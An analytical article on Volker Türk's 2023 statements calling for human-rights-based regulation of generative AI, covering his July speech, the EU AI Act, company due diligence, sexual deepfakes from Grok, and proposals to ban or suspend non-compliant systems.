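# Volker Türk's 2023 statements on generative AI and human rights

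## Türk's office and his statements on AI in 2023

Volker Türk is an Austrian lawyer and the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's senior human rights official. During 2023 he spoke and wrote repeatedly about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code on request. He wanted governments to base AI regulation on human rights law, and by July he was also proposing that they ban or suspend systems that cannot operate in line with that law.

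Most of Türk's earlier career concerned refugees. According to the biography on the UN Internet Governance Forum's programme page *High Level Session II*, he holds a doctorate in international law from the University of Vienna and worked for the UN refugee agency in Malaysia, Kuwait, the Balkans and the Democratic Republic of the Congo before becoming its Assistant High Commissioner for Protection. In 2019 he moved to the office of the UN Secretary-General, where he later coordinated policy. He became UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on 17 October 2022. The General Assembly gave him a second four-year term on 24 July 2026 by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk as UN human rights* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the renewal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türk's term as UN human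 rights chief extended despite US warnings*.

### What the High Commissioner can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly's resolution *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1993) created Türk's post and left the appointment to the Secretary-General. He runs the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), a UN department based in Geneva. He can send staff to investigate abuses, publish what they find, criticise governments in public and advise them on their laws. He cannot make binding rules or fine companies, and he needs a government's consent to work on its territory.

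In March 2023, Türk (2023) reported in *Global Update To The UN Human Rights Council By Volker Türk* that his staff had documented at least 1,076 victims of violations and abuses in Burkina Faso over six months. He also said that OHCHR had held long consultations with Bangladesh about its Digital Security Act. Courts there were still imposing criminal sentences under the act, and he could only urge the government to amend it. In May he told journalists that he had asked Russia for access but had not received it.

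Limited funding also constrains OHCHR's work, including its work on AI. At the May press conference, recorded in UNOG Newsroom's *OHCHR Press Conference 24 May 2023* (2023), Türk said OHCHR's budget the previous year was about 390 million dollars, a third of it from the UN's regular budget and the rest from voluntary contributions. He had 94 field presences to pay for and wanted to double the budget. Two days later, Dupraz-Dobias (2023) reported in a Geneva newsletter that human rights groups, including OHCHR, worried that they lacked the people and funds to offset large technology companies' influence on lawmakers.

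Türk made several of his statements on AI at or around the Human Rights Council, which is separate from his office. The Council's 47 member states, elected by the General Assembly, debate human rights in Geneva and adopt non-binding resolutions. Türk reports to the Council and OHCHR serves as its secretariat, but he has no vote there. The Council can assign work to OHCHR, and it did so on AI well before ChatGPT. According to ITU's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*, the Council asked OHCHR in a resolution to hold a one-day expert seminar on how profiling, automated decision-making and machine learning might affect the right to privacy. In July 2023 the UN Human Rights Council (2023) adopted another resolution touching on technology, in which it noted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

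Türk has no legislative power, and his case for regulation depends on standards that already exist. OHCHR argued in a submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, that countries in every region have accepted the human rights framework and that its treaties already bind them. On this view, a High Commissioner who talks about AI is reminding governments of obligations they took on long ago, and the open question is how to apply them to a new technology.

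Those treaties bind states, but private companies build most generative AI. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011, address this gap. Under the principles, states must protect people against abuses by companies by passing and enforcing suitable laws. Companies must respect human rights in their own operations, whether or not the local government requires it. Victims must have a remedy, for instance through a court or a complaints procedure.

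The Principles ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding out whom their activities may harm, preventing that harm and reporting publicly on what they have done. For a chatbot developer, this could mean checking whether the training data expose private information, testing whether the answers disadvantage a particular group, and repeating these checks after release, when people use the product in ways the developer did not foresee. The expectations for companies have legal force only where a state writes them into law, so appealing to the Principles is different from calling for regulation, and Türk did both.

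### Why generative AI was on the agenda

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six weeks after Türk took office. Less than eighteen months later, according to Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights*, generative AI dominated "almost every sphere of life, public and private".

Türk's first statement on the subject came in February 2023. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, reported it alongside news that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, had called that week for regulation of AI in defence. The same report mentioned drones that kill without human intervention, breaches of privacy, biased algorithms and a new app that could write "all sorts of written content in seconds". By late May, people who had helped create the technology were also issuing warnings. Dupraz-Dobias described them coming forward "one by one", most of them concerned about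 disinformation.

### The statements in order

Türk raised AI on at least eight occasions in 2023, sometimes as his whole subject and sometimes in a sentence or two of a long speech about wars and repression.

| Date (2023) | Venue | Kind of statement | Main request concerning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Geneva | Short written statement | Businesses and governments should quickly develop "effective guardrails" |
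| 27 February | Human Rights Council, opening of the 52nd session | Speech | Less use of digital technology for profit and oppression, more investment in it against poverty, climate change and inequality |
| 7 March | Human Rights Council, 52nd session | Annual survey of human rights worldwide | Fresh thinking, political leadership and money for new challenges, AI among them |
| 24 May | Press conference, Geneva | Opening statement and answers to questions | Human rights "baked into AI" from start to finish |
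| 12 July | Side event of the Council's 53rd session, Geneva | Speech devoted to AI | Regulation based on human rights; a ban or suspension for systems that cannot comply |
| 8 November | None (published letter) | Open letter to the EU, with an annex | Ground the EU's AI Act firmly in human rights |
| 30 November | Generative AI Summit, Geneva | Opening remarks | Give human rights their due weight in rules for generative AI |
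| 11–12 December | 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Geneva | Address to heads of state, followed by round tables | Leaders should work out how to protect people and their rights amid digital change |

Türk gave a keynote on generative AI at Stanford University in February 2024, though it sometimes appears alongside his 2023 statements. The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024) covered it five days later, on 19 February.

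The statement of February 2023 was very short. Türk said that he was "deeply disturbed by the potential for harm" of recent advances in AI, and that "human agency, human dignity and all human rights are at serious risk". He called on business and governments to develop "effective guardrails" quickly. OHCHR, he added, would follow the matter closely, offer its expertise and see to it that human rights stayed central. (There is a small disagreement about the date. Rutnam, in *Advances in artificial intelligence raises concerns*, gave it as Sunday 19 February, but Dawn placed it on the Saturday, and The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, had already published the story on the 18th.)

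Türk came to use "guardrails" as a general word for the legal rules and company safeguards that should limit harm from AI. In February he gave the word almost no detail. He did not say whether he meant legislation or voluntary commitments, or which uses of AI worried him most. He addressed businesses and governments together, without separating their duties as the Guiding Principles do. His warning was clear, but it was not specific enough to draft legislation from.

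The two speeches that followed at the Human Rights Council added little. On 27 February, in *Opening Remarks By UN High Commissioner For Human Rights Volker Türk*, Türk (2023) listed AI among the disguises in which past oppression can return, describing it as "blurring fact and fiction and raising uncharted risks". On 7 March he presented his yearly survey of more than 40 countries, which mentioned AI and surveillance in a single sentence near the end, as part of a "surge of new human rights challenges". UN News' *UN rights chief calls for fresh thinking to tackle global challenges* (2023) gave AI more prominence than the speech had, mentioning it near the top of the report.

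On 24 May Türk met the Geneva press corps for almost an hour. The UN's transcript is machine-generated and garbles some names, so its wording may not be exact. Most of his opening statement dealt with Myanmar, Sudan, Afghanistan and other crises. Towards the end he turned to AI, "particularly generative AI", and said its opportunities and risks were both immense. He said human rights needed to be "baked into AI" throughout its life cycle, and that governments and companies both had to do more to put guardrails in place. The mention of a life cycle was new, and it implies that checking a finished product is too late, because the choices that affect people's rights begin with data collection.

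During questions, a reporter asked whether any countries were handling AI and data privacy well. Türk named none and instead described where the difficulty lay, starting with technical standards, the detailed specifications that engineers agree on so that products work together. At a recent event of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, he had met people who write these standards. He said their work is "where the rubber hits the road when it comes to human rights".

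Türk also noted that some of the people developing ChatGPT had themselves asked for regulation, and said that "when that happens, you get worried". But government departments, he said, often lack the expertise that companies have. He asked how public officials could match it, and how they could get human rights into the rules as well as the standards, but he offered no solution that morning. He also said there was "absolutely no doubt" that the world needs AI for medicine and for dealing with climate change.

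Türk had praised the European Union's progress on digital regulation, especially on privacy, when answering an earlier question about Microsoft's plans for a data centre in Saudi Arabia. He also pointed out that much of the world had not made the same progress. In the autumn, he made his most detailed requests to the EU.

Türk's first full-length statement on AI, *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (Türk, 2023), came on 12 July and addressed "what the limits should be on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies". He called for assessments of a system's effects on human rights before, during and after its use, for independent oversight, and for a ban or suspension where a system could not meet human rights standards. In his open letter of 8 November, he turned from principles to the text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then under negotiation.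 According to excerpts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights highlights issues with AI Act*, he attached OHCHR's analysis of the Act and discussed issues including which systems should count as high-risk.

The summit of 30 November was aimed more at companies. OHCHR's B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to the technology industry, organised it to define what human rights due diligence means for AI in practice, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit* (2023). Three days earlier, the project had announced three papers on generative AI in its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023). Türk opened the summit by saying that most of the policy initiatives then under way were inconsistent with one another and often gave human rights too little emphasis, according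 to the summary in Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). Nine months after the first warning, OHCHR had put forward proposals for lawmakers and guidance for companies.

On 11 and 12 December 2023, OHCHR marked the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. About 2,200 people took part in Geneva, including more than 16 heads of state and government (UNOG Newsroom, *End of High-Level Event Commemorating the 75th Anniversary*, 2023). Türk addressed the leaders on the second day and asked them to discuss four areas, listing digital transformation second, after peace and security.

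Aliran's *UN rights chief calls for human rights-centric policymaking amid global crises* reproduces the full text, in which the passage on technology takes up only a few lines. Türk acknowledged "immense potential benefits" but said that AI, neuro-technology, cyber-crime, surveillance and bioweapons put human dignity and human agency at risk, which is close to what he had said in February. He ended by asking "how to protect our humanity and our rights in this new universe". He did not mention the AI Act or the bans and suspensions from his July speech. He also thanked more than 155 states for their human rights pledges for the anniversary, but AI was not among the subjects he picked out.

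Türk treated the other three areas in the same way, and the address was meant to start a discussion, so this was not a retreat. Still, the address suggests that how much he asked for depended on his audience as well as on when he spoke. He was most specific with specialists and with legislators considering a bill, and stayed general with heads of state, who had more power to act than anyone else he spoke to that year.

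The leaders discussed his question in a round table on digital technologies. Slovenian President Nataša Pirc Musar said there that innovation "must reflect universal human values" and encouraged countries to invest more in technology that addresses social problems, according to UN News' *‘Rebuild a foundation of hope’ for global human rights*.

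## The case for regulation based on human rights

Türk made his fullest case for regulation in a speech on 12 July, five months before the anniversary. Many in his audience had been warning about AI's harms for years. He acknowledged that AI could improve forecasting, give more people access to knowledge and speed up science. But he said societies also had to set limits, by which he meant regulation, to get those benefits.

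### The argument of the July speech

Türk based his case on harm that AI was already causing, and he stressed that generative AI was only part of the problem. Systems that predict who will commit a crime had already reinforced discrimination and weakened the presumption of innocence. Facial recognition could put public spaces under mass surveillance. He also mentioned censorship, social control and lethal autonomous weapons. He said policymakers and developers had reacted too slowly to the warnings, and he did not want the world to delay as it had on climate change.

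Türk presented only one of these examples, crime prediction, as a harm already on record. He presented the others as things that AI could do. He gave no example of harm from a chatbot or an image generator, which is a gap in a case for regulating generative AI. His office began to address this gap that autumn.

By September 2026, Türk had also told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. He asked for agreed red lines and independent verification. This danger has no victims yet, so studying past victims gives regulators less guidance about it.

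In July 2023 Türk described two schools of thought on regulation. In the first, which the Human Rights Research Center summarises as "risk-based only", developers identify and reduce the risks of their own products and largely assess themselves. Türk objected that this gives companies a lot of responsibility, more than some of them want, and leaves clear gaps in the rules. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it chooses which risks to examine, it may test for crashes and data leaks but never check whether the software ranks women lower, and the women who are turned down would have no way of knowing.

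Under the approach Türk favoured, human rights principles apply throughout a system's life, from data collection to design, release and use. For example, a company that makes software to rank job applicants would have to look for bias in the past hiring decisions it uses as training data, and test the rankings before selling the software. Employers would have to keep monitoring the results.

Türk argued against relying on companies to regulate themselves because he thought the world had already learned from social media that self-regulation is not enough. He made this point in one sentence, without details. The comparison is plausible, but by mid-2023 developers of generative AI had had little time to show whether they could regulate themselves.

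Türk's last premise was that a suitable standard already exists. At Stanford in February 2024 he called human rights law the "one cross-cutting set of laws we have in place", according to Stanford HAI. In CircleID's *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like?*, Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, argued that the codes of ethics many bodies had written for AI can supplement human rights law, but that none is likely to match its status or international recognition.

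### What Türk wanted the rules to contain

Türk wanted lawmakers to begin with the people whom AI harms or is likely to harm, and to make "serious efforts to bring them to the table". He singled out women, minorities and marginalised people because bias in AI affects them disproportionately. He also asked for particular attention to justice, law enforcement, migration, social protection and financial services. People can seldom ignore decisions made in these areas. Digital rights campaigners at AUDRi later repeated most of Türk's requirements almost word for word in *A Global Agreement on Regulating AI*.

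Türk wanted systems assessed before, during and after their use. The later assessments matter particularly for generative AI, because its developers may not foresee how people will use it. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke on the panel after Türk's keynote at the university, said the team that released ChatGPT had not imagined people using it to write code.

Türk also asked for transparency, independent oversight and effective remedies, above all where the state itself uses AI. If a government system rejects a woman's claim for housing benefit, transparency means that she learns a machine was involved and what information it used. Independent oversight allows someone outside the benefits agency to examine the system. An effective remedy lets her overturn the decision and recover the money.

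Türk did not say in July 2023 who would carry out the oversight. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in 2026, he was more specific about one part of it, human control over a system in use. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he said that human oversight is a "rubber stamp" unless an identified person has the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system.

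Some of Türk's proposals required no new law. He told governments to enforce existing rules on data protection and competition, as well as those for sectors such as health and finance. A data protection authority, for example, can already act against a chatbot developer that misuses personal information. Türk added that a human rights approach to AI would achieve little where the wider legal system did not respect human rights.

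Türk also warned against letting the industry define the legal framework. He valued companies' contributions but wanted a full democratic process, with "laws shaped by all stakeholders". Such a process has become harder to arrange. According to the Council of Europe, civil society groups told its human rights commissioner in November 2025 that technology companies were lobbying more while campaigners faced a severe funding crisis.

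Türk ended by saying it might be worth exploring an international advisory body for especially risky technologies, though he did not think it would solve the immediate problem. The body would advise on how to bring regulatory standards into line with human rights and the rule of law, publish the results of its discussions and make recommendations on governing AI. The UN Secretary-General had already suggested something similar for the Global Digital Compact. Because Türk did not ask for the body to have power to inspect companies or enforce rules, governments could have ignored its advice, but they could also have agreed fairly easily to create it. The UN later set up advisory bodies on AI.

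### Company due diligence and its limits

In July, Türk said that his office was working with companies on guidance for generative AI. At the Generative AI Summit on 30 November, he described the technology as a "paradox of progress" and warned of digital fakes in the 2024 elections, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*. He said that the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for responsible business might not be enough by themselves, and that governments also needed laws and international agreements rooted in human rights. He promised to keep pressing for remedies for victims and told technology companies that they shared responsibility for providing them.

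The guidance came from the UN B-Tech Project, which had spent six months on research and consultation. One of its three papers covers the responsible development and use of generative AI, another classifies the technology's harms to human rights, and the third surveys what companies were already doing. The project recommended a "smart-mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. It also wanted thorough due diligence from the developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. A flaw in one of these models can reappear in every product built on it.

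In September, B-Tech had set out what it expected from lawmakers in a statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). It said companies should consider the full range of human rights, deal with the most severe risks, and look at both their suppliers and their customers' uses. Governments should back this with enforcement and give victims easy access to a remedy. As evidence that companies could do their part, B-Tech cited a human rights assessment of Google's celebrity recognition tool and one that Microsoft had commissioned of its cloud and AI services for businesses. Both show that an assessment is possible, but neither concerned a generator open to the public, where the range of uses is much wider.

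Due diligence also conflicts somewhat with Türk's July argument, because a company that carries it out is assessing itself, which is what he disliked about the risk-based school. His November remark partly resolves this, since a law can require the assessment and let an outsider check it.

### An example: sexual deepfakes

A company about to release an image generator that can edit photographs of people would begin its due diligence by asking whom the product could hurt. Many of those people will never use it or accept its terms of service, such as a woman whose colleague uploads her photograph. A sexual image made without her consent violates her privacy. Women are the usual targets, so the company also has a problem of discrimination, and if the photograph shows a child, the result is abuse material. Under the Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many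 people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Sexual deepfakes are severe on all three counts, and nobody can recall an image once others have copied it. The company should therefore give them much higher priority than harms such as unflattering portraits.

The company's next steps depend on its part in the harm. Its generator makes the picture the user requests, so the company at least contributes to the harm and should end that contribution. A prohibition in the terms of service does not achieve this. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, by the consultancy BSR, advises companies to work out how much leverage they have over a harm before they choose a response. A company that runs the generator on its own servers has plenty of leverage, since it can refuse requests to undress people, scan pictures before the user sees them, or switch off the editing of real people's photographs.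 If it lets people download the model instead, it gives up most of this leverage on release, so it has to solve the problem beforehand.

After release, testers keep trying to get around the blocks. The company publishes how many sexual images get through and how many requests it refuses. It also gives victims a quick way to have images removed and helps repair the damage.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed little sign of this work when it added image editing to its Grok chatbot in December 2025. Its terms of service prohibited violating a person's privacy and sexualising children, yet users could get Grok to "undress" real people, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). Grok produced about 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, or almost half a million a day, far too many for a complaints desk to handle one by one. Nearly half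 contained sexualised imagery of women, some real and some invented.

X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Five days later it promised to stop all users from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but it restricted the generation of such pictures only in places where they are illegal. These responses are weak by the standard of the Guiding Principles, because a subscriber can do as much harm as anyone else and a company's responsibility to respect human rights still applies in full where local law is lax. Human Rights Watch argued that a company which cannot mitigate such harm should consider ending the product. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation and xAI did not answer its questions, but these events support Türk's distrust of self-regulation better than his remark about social media did.

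### Risk-based rules can protect rights

Türk's contrast between two schools is too sharp. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) defines the two differently. It describes risk-based regulation as adjusting regulatory effort to the level of risk, and rights-based regulation as rules that apply whatever the level. Neither definition mentions self-assessment. A government can impose strict, binding rules based on risk, including risk to human rights.

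The EU's AI Act, for example, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and includes harm to fundamental rights. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to combine them, but it can give odd results. Suppose a police face-matching tool causes a wrongful arrest once in a million scans, with a severity of 1,000, and a shopping app annoys its user one time in ten, with a severity of 1. The expected harm per use is 0.001 for the police tool and 0.1 for the app, which makes the app look a hundred times worse. Yet if the police scan a million faces a day, they will wrongly arrest one person a day on average.

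Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act in effect puts severity first, so regulators consider how badly a system could interfere with people's rights before they consider how likely that is. The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, but it does not depend on how likely harm is in a given case. This focus on severity is close to B-Tech's advice about severe risks. Canales made a risk-based approach one of the five principles of her human rights framework, and Türk himself accepted risk classes in his *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act* (2023).

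Türk's worry about self-assessment is better supported. Under the Act, the provider of a system in a listed high-risk area can sometimes decide that its own product poses no significant risk and so avoid the stricter rules. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method of calculation suits them. A provider could treat any harm it has not observed as having zero probability, which would give it a reason to collect as little data as possible so that its product seemed safer. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) likewise calls the design of methods for assessing risks to rights the Act's "elephant in the room".

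Developers will have to do much of the assessment in any case because they know their systems best, and Canales accepts this. Türk can reasonably insist on a common method and an outside check. The two schools also still differ on remedies. The AI Act imposes no mandatory requirements on systems in its lowest risk class, so a person harmed by one has to rely on other laws. Someone who starts from human rights would say that she is owed a remedy whatever the system's risk class.

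### Treaties bind states

Human rights treaties do not bind companies, but this matters less for the examples in Türk's July speech than for chatbots and image generators. The speech's examples involve police forces, courts and armies, which are part of the state, so the treaties already cover their use of facial recognition or crime prediction.

For privately built systems, the reply rests on the state's duty to protect people. A government that lets a company violate people's privacy on a large scale may be failing in that duty, which it can fulfil by passing a law that does bind the company. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, made a similar case in *Regulation is crucial for responsible AI*. He acknowledged that human rights were meant to hold states to account, but said they now had to govern private power as well.

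The argument is legally sound, but it depends on governments being willing to act. The Council of Europe has adopted a treaty on AI and human rights, but Stoyanova (2025) found from the negotiating documents that states had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations. Voluntary measures have problems too. In a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the international lawyer Yuval Shany wrote that hopes of holding technology companies accountable for human rights violations "remain largely unmet", and he named B-Tech among the UN initiatives in the field. Türk was probably right to say in November that company frameworks needed to be backed by law.

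### Broad norms and conflicting rights

Engineers cannot program a right as broad as privacy directly into a model. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes fundamental rights as often undetermined and open to different interpretations, and Canales concedes that their broad wording makes them difficult to apply to new technologies. Rights also conflict with each other. To find out whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer may need data on ethnicity that applicants have good reason to keep private. A filter that blocks every altered picture of a politician would stop some deepfakes but also a good deal of satire.

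Human rights lawyers are used to such conflicts. When a government restricts a right such as privacy or free expression, they ask whether the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Courts can do this without assigning privacy a monetary value. Gasiola and colleagues point out that judges can rank one interference as more serious than another, and a series of such rulings gradually shows how much weight each right carries. But this takes years, and a developer about to release a product needs an answer sooner.

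Legislators can address human rights problems with specific rules. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to let developers process personal data, with safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which settles part of the problem of bias in hiring. The amendment also bars providers from marketing a system that makes sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate technical safeguards against doing so, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That rule has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

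An engineer can apply this much more easily than a general right to privacy, because it specifies the output to prevent and the use of technical means to prevent it. The word "adequate" is still debatable, since no filter catches everything and someone has to decide how many failures in a million requests are too many.

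## Banning or suspending AI systems until safeguards exist

In the strictest proposal of his July speech, Türk said that AI technologies that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law should be "banned or suspended" until "adequate" safeguards were in place. He gave the proposal one sentence and did not say which technologies he meant.

Türk's legal test is whether anyone can operate the technology without violating human rights, regardless of how powerful or new it is. He spoke of "technologies", which leaves the test's scope unclear because legality usually depends on use. Police officers can unlock their phones with facial recognition without violating anyone's rights, but using similar software on a demonstration may violate the rights of thousands. The test therefore makes most sense if it applies to a system in a particular use.

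A suspension, rather than a ban, suits a use of AI that safeguards might later make lawful. Türk called for transparency, independent oversight and effective remedies just before he asked for "such adequate safeguards", in the wording that AUDRi repeated, so those are probably the safeguards he wanted in place before a suspension ended. If so, a company could not end a suspension merely by making its product more accurate.

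### Bachelet's 2021 report

Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, had made a similar recommendation in September 2021 in *The right to privacy in the digital age*, an OHCHR report that the Human Rights Council had requested. She asked states to ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and to suspend the sale and use of systems that carry a high risk to human rights "unless and until adequate safeguards" exist.

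For example, Bachelet wanted bans on social scoring by governments and on systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds. She also wanted a moratorium on facial recognition and similar technology in public spaces.

Türk merged the two recommendations into one that is weaker if read literally. Suppose a city buys untested software to decide which families social workers should visit. Bachelet would have kept it switched off because the risk is high and takes time to assess. Under Türk's wording, the city could use it until somebody established that it could not comply with the law. He probably did not intend this, since he also asked for assessments before use, but Bachelet's wording is better for a technology that nobody has examined yet.

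### The difference from a pause in training

Türk's proposal was also quite different from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories would use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

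The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, and suggested that it could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power.

The two proposals could have opposite effects. A police force could have kept using an old crime-prediction program throughout the pause, because the program was already on sale and needed little computing power. Türk's rule would stop the program if it could not comply with human rights law, but it would not stop a laboratory from training a successor to GPT-4. He did not ask for a halt to generative AI itself. His September 2026 call for agreed limits on advanced AI, reported by Katanich, was closer to the institute's concerns.

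### Three cases

If police used live facial recognition to look for five wanted suspects among 50,000 people at a football match, and the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, they would get about 50 false alerts and at most five correct ones. Cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand would reduce the false alerts to about five. Bachelet wanted authorities to show that such systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects before using them, and the improved software might meet that standard.

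However, the police would still have scanned 50,000 faces, almost all belonging to people nobody suspected of anything. OHCHR also objected that this technology stops people from going about their lives unobserved, which affects their freedom to assemble and speak. Better software does not solve that problem and may make it worse by making people easier to track.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that campaigns for free expression, found three common reasons for banning such technologies: inaccuracy, risks to rights that nobody can mitigate, and a greater imbalance of power between institutions and individuals. Only inaccuracy is likely to go away as the technology improves. A ban on routine scanning of crowds is therefore easier to defend than a suspension, though it is harder to defend banning a short search for a kidnapped child.

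Bachelet's report noted that tools for predicting whether individuals will commit crimes can reproduce past bias in policing, and that outsiders often cannot see how these tools reach their results. It also said that a prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. If software correctly gives a man a 30% chance of committing a burglary within a year, seven in ten people with his score will not commit one. Correcting biased data would not make the score evidence that he has done something, because it would still be a statistic about similar people. Searching his home because of the score alone fails Türk's test, and no obvious safeguard would change that. The objection would be much weaker if a charity used the same score to offer him a place on a training course.

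People can use a general-purpose chatbot lawfully to translate a letter or revise for an exam, so Türk's rule would not ban the product as a whole. It may still bar particular uses. For example, it would stop an immigration office from letting the chatbot reject asylum claims without explanation or appeal.

The rule is harder to apply when the same function has both lawful and harmful uses, as image editing does. The EU's 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes is a good example of how legislators can handle this. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU regulation that amended the AI Act, a person who makes lawful use of a generator that lacks adequate safeguards does not break the ban, even if the provider does. For a provider that never intended its system to make such images, the ban works much like a suspension, since the provider can presumably return to the market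 once it fixes the safeguards.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Türk did not say who should apply his rule. In 2021 OHCHR had proposed courts, parliamentary bodies and administrative agencies, including data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies and national human rights institutions, with a dedicated AI regulator to keep their decisions consistent. These bodies would bring a lot of expertise, but unless the law gave at least one of them the power to order a stop, the police could keep using a system that all of them had criticised.

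Bachelet's report is more helpful than the July speech on questions of evidence. For facial recognition in public, it put the burden of proof on the authorities that want to use the technology. It also advised states to avoid systems that could seriously harm people's rights and that nobody can audit properly. Under this approach, a government department that kept the necessary records secret could not defend a system by saying that its critics lacked proof.

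There is no general standard for when safeguards are adequate. For its ban on sexual images, the European Union treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

A company could reasonably object that the rule is too vague to follow, since human rights are broad and can conflict. The best reply is that courts already apply the tests of necessity and proportionality, which OHCHR breaks down into fairly practical questions: whether the measure can achieve its aim, how important that aim is, what the measure will do to people, and whether something less intrusive would work equally well. Governments should also consider the combined effect of a new surveillance tool and those they already have.

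The answers to these questions can rule out using a system. OHCHR cites a Dutch court ruling that stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud because it violated the right to privacy, a decision the court could reach without a list of banned technologies. The system let authorities combine data on people's employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and they had used it to target poor and minority neighbourhoods.

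But the Dutch authorities had already used the system by the time the court stopped it. Judges usually can't rule until someone brings a case with specific facts, while a company wants to know whether it may sell a product before it starts building it. Türk's rule is precise enough for a court and probably for a well-staffed regulator, but companies and police forces need more specific prohibitions.

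### The November letter and the AI Act

Türk supported bans on several uses of AI in an open letter on 8 November 2023, about a month before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. In its annex, he and his office addressed the disputed parts of the bill and supported bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition, which Bachelet's report had criticised but not named among the uses to ban. They also described police scanning of crowds as "indiscriminate" and welcomed the European Parliament's strong position on the subject.

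The table compares the letter's main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024 and gives the position in December 2026.

| Request in the letter | What the adopted Act provides | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not be able to exempt themselves from the high-risk class | A provider can decide that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but must document this and register the system | Refused: Article 6(3) and (4) | Exemption kept; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
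| Strict limits or bans on remote biometric surveillance | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions | Partly met: Article 5(1)(h) | In force |
| Ban on biometric categorisation by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, religion, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation; gender is not on the list | Partly met: Article 5(1)(g) | In force |
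| Ban on inferring emotions | Ban only in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met: Article 5(1)(f) | In force |
| Ban on individual crime prediction | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met: Article 5(1)(d) | In force |
| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces | Ban on building or expanding facial recognition databases in this way | Met: Article 5(1)(e) | In force |
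| Thorough rights impact assessments by public and private users | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Partly met: Article 27 | Starts in December 2027, in simplified form |
| Open and accountable standard-setting | Balanced representation of interests, but no guarantee of free public access to standards | Partly met: Article 40 | Most standards unfinished |
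| No blanket exemption for national security | Exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Refused: Article 2(3) | Exemption kept |

Türk endorsed several positions that the Parliament had already taken, and EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) listed him as one of several backers of its bans while talks were still under way. The overlap is therefore not evidence that he influenced the Act.

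The refusal on self-exemption is less serious than it looks, because a system in a listed area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. A company cannot use the exemption for software that ranks job applicants, though it probably can for software that only sorts applications into folders. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification. These may leave companies less room to interpret the rules in their own favor.

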